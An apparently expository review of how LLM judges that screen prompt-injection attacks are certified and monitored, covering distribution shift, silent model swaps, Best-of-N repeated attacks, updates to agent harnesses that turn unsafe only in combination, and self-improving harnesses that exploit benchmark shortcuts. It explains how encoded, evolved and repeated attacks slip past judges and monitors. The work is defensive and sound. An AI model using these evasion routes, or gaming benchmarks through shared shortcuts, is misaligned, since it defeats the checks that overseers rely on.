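Suppose a judge misses 2 per cent of plainly worded attacks and 40 per cent of attacks in an unusual encoding. If encoded attacks make up 5 per cent of all attacks, the judge misses 3.9 per cent overall and can pass a test with a 5 per cent limit. If attackers later use the encoding in 20 per cent of attacks, the judge misses 9.6 per cent, although neither the judge nor its prompt has changed. New users can have the same effect if they send more of the requests that the judge handles badly. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for this loss of agreement between a fixed judge and people as the cases change.

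*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives a bound on the damage for agents' tool calls. In general form, with P as the distribution of the held-out cases, Q as the new distribution and R_Q as the error rate under Q, it is

$$R_Q \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In the example it is 15 percentage points, so the judge misses at most 20 per cent of attacks. Developers seldom know this distance. If the held-out data contain no examples of a new kind of attack, the distance is at least that kind's share of attacks, and the judge may miss every attack of that kind.

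New kinds of attack are fairly easy to produce. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, ran an automated search for attacks on agents that had already become resistant to a fixed set of attacks. They later tested 82 attacks from this search on four other agent set-ups, and 43 also succeeded against all four.

A developer who can name the kinds of case in advance can certify each kind separately. If the judge misses at most 5 per cent of every kind, it misses at most 5 per cent of any mixture of them. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many held-out cases this requires for a gate with a 10 per cent error limit and a true error rate of 5 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of certification, a single group needs 179 cases. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If the true rate is 9 per cent, each of the fifty needs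 13,407.

If only the mixture has changed, the developer can reweight the old cases instead of collecting new ones. In the example, each encoded attack would count 4 times and each plain one 0.84 times, which makes 1,000 labelled attacks about as informative as 680 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives conditions under which such weights control risk in the new population, and warns that large weights may require larger samples. Estimating the weights from data adds further error. Reweighting can't account for kinds of attack missing from the held-out data.

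*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends preparing for future shifts by running the certification separately on ordinary data and on data that imitate a shift, then using the stricter of the two thresholds. This protects against a future shift only if the imitation is at least as hard as the real one.

### Re-certification and monitoring

After a change, the developer can repeat the held-out test with fresh labels. This restores the full guarantee, but only for the conditions in which the new cases arose. It also requires at least as many labelled cases as the first test. With a limit of 1 per cent, twelve monthly zero-failure tests that share a failure level of 0.05 need 546 attacks each, compared with 299 for a single test. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) reports that with small samples or limits as strict as 5 per cent, certification often leaves nothing to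 deploy.

Another option is to adjust the system's threshold continually. Adaptive conformal inference makes the threshold stricter after an error and slightly more lenient after a correct result. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared it with a fixed threshold on data sorted by date or source document. The fixed threshold exceeded the risk limit in 15 of 25 settings, and the adaptive one in 1. The adaptive method gives a weaker guarantee, because it controls the average error over a long run, which can include bad periods. It also needs a continuing supply of labels. When the researchers moved a system to a different data set on which the model was too inaccurate, both methods exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 runs, and the runs that met it withheld almost every output.

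Monitoring provides an even weaker guarantee. It can limit the chance of a false alarm and make a large change likely to be detected, but it does not limit the errors made before detection. Suppose people label 100 random attacks a month, and an alarm is raised if the judge missed ten or more. If the judge's miss rate is exactly at the 5 per cent limit, the chance of an alarm is about 3 per cent a month. If the miss rate rises to 9.6 per cent, the chance of an alarm in the first month is only about 50 per cent.

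Signals that need no human labels are cheaper, but they don't directly measure the judge's errors. In *SHIFT-JEV*'s tests, detectors based on inputs or the model's confidence all missed a change in how common each class was. A simple test on the frequency of each decision detected it in 95 to 99 per cent of the affected streams. Such a test would be little use against the encoded attacks, because if attacks are 1 per cent of traffic, the judge's extra misses change the share of requests it blocks by only 0.06 percentage points.

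*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that monitors its judge and repairs the rubric when the judge fails. Each week, people relabel about 300 explanations, with extra weight on new catalogue items. The team scores the judge and each human rater against the majority label, and the judge fails if it scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This standard becomes more lenient when the raters disagree more. After a failure, the rubric is revised and a person reviews it before release. The team keeps the old rubric in case it has to revert. Reading the cases also revealed gaps in the rubric that agreement statistics could not reveal.

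### A judge that changes without notice

A certificate for a judge's prompt applies only to the model the developer tested it with. In Jawad and colleagues' experiments, the same unoptimised prompt missed 60 per cent of the BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o-mini and 38 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini. If a provider replaces the model behind a service without announcing it, the developer may be relying on an old certificate for an untested judge. Developers can prevent this by specifying a fixed model version, where the provider allows it.

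An update to the judge also corrupts any monitor that relies on it. If average scores fall, the product may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two with anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge keeps re-scoring. A change in the product cannot affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge has changed. Li tracks this gap with a betting account like the one in PACE, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set level. The rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before the product monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards.

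In Li's main experiment, the method reached the right verdict in all 60 runs where one Gemini model replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs where the grading prompt became stricter. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on a rolling window, raised false alarms on 75 per cent of unchanged streams.

The judge has to re-score the anchors often enough, or a change in the judge can set off the product alarm first. Anchors also detect only changes that affect the anchor items. An update that altered only the judge's verdicts on a newer kind of request would leave the gap unchanged. After the anchors raise an alarm, the developer still needs a new certificate for the changed judge.

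### Repeated attempts

A miss rate of 5 per cent refers to one try per attack. If an attacker makes 20 independent tries, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

To keep this probability at 5 per cent, the judge could miss no more than 0.26 per cent of single tries. The zero-failure test for that limit takes 1,169 attacks instead of 59.

In practice, an attacker's tries are not independent. The judges in CPS and CRISP always return the same verdict on the same text, so an attacker has to change the wording, and a judge that detects one version often detects others. Jawad and colleagues measured this effect using Best-of-N jailbreaking. They took 30 attacks from the BIPIA test data and prepared many altered versions of each. An attack succeeded at budget N if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, allowed at least one of its first N versions.

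The prompt that CRISP had certified at α = 0.10 let through at most 7 per cent of attacks, even after 100 tries at each. Of the two prompts optimised without a safety constraint, MIPROv2's let through 80 per cent by 40 tries and GEPA's by 100. The certified prompt had missed 2 per cent of attacks in the ordinary test. If the tries had been independent, it would have let through 87 per cent of attacks after 100 tries, so its misses must have been concentrated on a few attacks.

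Jawad and colleagues treat this experiment as a diagnostic and state that their guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who makes repeated queries. Another certified prompt could do much worse without contradicting their theorem. The sample is also small, since 7 per cent is only two of 30 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 20 per cent. Every judge faced the same prepared versions, so no attacker learned from a judge's replies. The certified prompt was also much stricter in general, which probably explains part of its resistance. It passed only 58 per cent of benign inputs, compared with 90 per cent for GEPA's prompt and 88 per cent for MIPROv2's.

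A developer can extend a guarantee to cover repeated attempts by changing what counts as a case. If one case is an attacker with up to 20 tries, and an error is any success among them, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the share of attackers who succeed. The developer must then label whole series of attempts instead of single attacks, and the bound assumes that future attackers search in the same way as those in the test. Limiting the number of tries per account also helps, but attackers can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

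### Updates that fail together

Certifying two updates separately does not certify a system that contains both. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group that may use the stored bank accounts. Another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

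They looked for such failures among updates that existing self-improvement methods had generated for an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. For each request and pair of updates, they ran the original harness, the harness with each update alone, and the harness with both. They kept a pair only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was safe and left the agent able to do its task. They then counted the violations that appeared only with both updates, and read each run's record to confirm the cause. The last column gives the failures that remained with a runtime monitor running.

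| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Unsafe with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues also found 18 failures that occurred only when three updates were combined, although each update and each pair was safe. They point out that the rates show that such failures occur but don't measure how common they are in deployed systems. For example, the 22 failures in the AgentDojo tests are closely related because the tests used 60 variants of one banking task and only eleven updates.

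A gate that tests each complete new version, as in Statistical Gödel Machines, tests the combination of updates, but only on held-out cases that use both. If one request in 1,000 uses both, a test of 299 cases has a 74 per cent chance of including no such request. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that re-evaluates the whole harness still left 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten stored versions of each of three components give 1,300 combinations of two or three components, and one more version of any component adds 120.

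The runtime monitor checks a combination of stored items only when it arises. It keeps a map of items that might interact, in which one link can join two or more items. When an update arrives, the program proposes new links near the changed item and a language model discards the implausible ones. If all the items in a link become active for the same action, a checker examines the action before it takes effect. The monitor checked 20 to 34 per cent of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

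The checker applied the same safety criterion that Zhang and colleagues used to count failures. The results are therefore good evidence that the monitor picks the right moments to check, but weaker evidence that a checker in real use would detect the harm.

### Shortcuts shared by every test case

The fourth premise fails when a test measures the wrong thing. HC-RLHF, for example, certifies the average score that its own cost model gives a model. The premise can also fail when every label is correct, if all the tasks in a benchmark share a feature that a candidate can exploit. Held-out tasks share that feature too, so testing on them doesn't reveal the problem.

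Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, found such a feature in OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In these documents, a table begins on the next line of text after 95 per cent of unit statements, such as "in millions of dollars". A harness that looks for units just above each table would do well on any OfficeQA question, including held-out ones, but could fail on documents with a different layout.

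Their method, CHASE, tests candidates on counterfactual versions of the benchmark, which keep the questions, answers and evidence but change how the agent receives them. A proposer edits the harness, and a second model, the challenger, searches for a change of presentation that removes as much of the improvement as possible. Programs check that the change has left the tasks intact. If fresh tasks confirm the loss, CHASE adds the altered version to an archive, and later candidates must keep their gains on every version in it. For a harness H and an initial harness H₀, the loss under version b is

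$$\Delta_b = \big[R(H) - R(H_0)\big] - \big[R_b(H) - R_b(H_0)\big]$$

where R is the score on the original benchmark and R_b the score on the altered one. Subtracting the initial harness's scores allows for versions that are harder for every system.

In the first OfficeQA round, an edited harness scored 8.2 points above the initial one. When the challenger changed the format of the search results, the edited harness scored 5.1 points below the initial one. The clearest evidence comes from Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark in which Zhu and colleagues planted shortcuts that they could later remove.

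| Harness | With shortcuts | Without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| HarnessEvolve, which validates on held-out tasks | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points with the shortcuts present but only 3.0 without them. CHASE gained 5.3 and 23.1 points.

The results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, point the same way but are much less certain. HarnessEvolve's gain over the initial harness fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points under the altered version, while CHASE kept 10.5 of its 11.4 points. There were only 21 certification tasks with five runs each, and HarnessEvolve's gain shrank because it had four fewer successes in 105 runs and the initial harness had one more.

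A theorem extends the archive's results to shortcuts that no single test removes. Let L be the gain that would disappear if every shortcut were gone, and Γ̂ the largest loss measured on any archived version. K is the smallest number of archived changes that together remove every shortcut. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L \le K\left(\hat\Gamma + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{n}}\right) + (K-1)\rho$$

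where |𝒜| is the number of versions in the archive, including the original, n is the number of sealed tasks, and ρ is the most by which the loss from two changes together can exceed the sum of their separate losses. A finite set of tests can therefore limit the effect of all shortcuts at once, which no number of ordinary held-out tasks can do.

Nobody knows K or ρ for a real benchmark. If the archived changes together cannot remove every shortcut, K is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Even if K is 1, the margin is 68 points with the 76 sealed OfficeQA questions, two versions and δ = 0.05. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 questions. Zhu and colleagues prove separately that if the challenger fails to confirm a loss in a round, the damage from every valid change is limited. That result assumes the challenger has found the most damaging change for its search tasks, but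 a language model is not guaranteed to find it.

### One layer among several

Jawad and colleagues recommend treating a certified prompt as one layer of defence, alongside monitoring for changed conditions and adaptive attacks. These layers can cover each other's gaps. A certificate limits errors before deployment, when a monitor has nothing to observe. A monitor can detect changed conditions that the certificate doesn't cover, and a limit on repeated attempts protects against persistent attackers.

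The objection is that layers often depend on the same premise and then fail together, as correlated verifiers do. Adding another layer with the same premise hardly helps. Li's unanchored monitor has this weakness if it uses the same judge as the gate, because one silent update to the judge affects both. A certificate and a monthly audit share the weakness if they rely on the same list of severe errors, because neither counts a harm missing from the list.

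The objection is a reason to choose layers that rely on different premises, not to abandon layering. A program that refuses any payment above a fixed amount still works when the attacks are new, the attacker has tried a hundred times and the provider has replaced the judge. Its premises are that every payment passes through it and that the limit is low enough.
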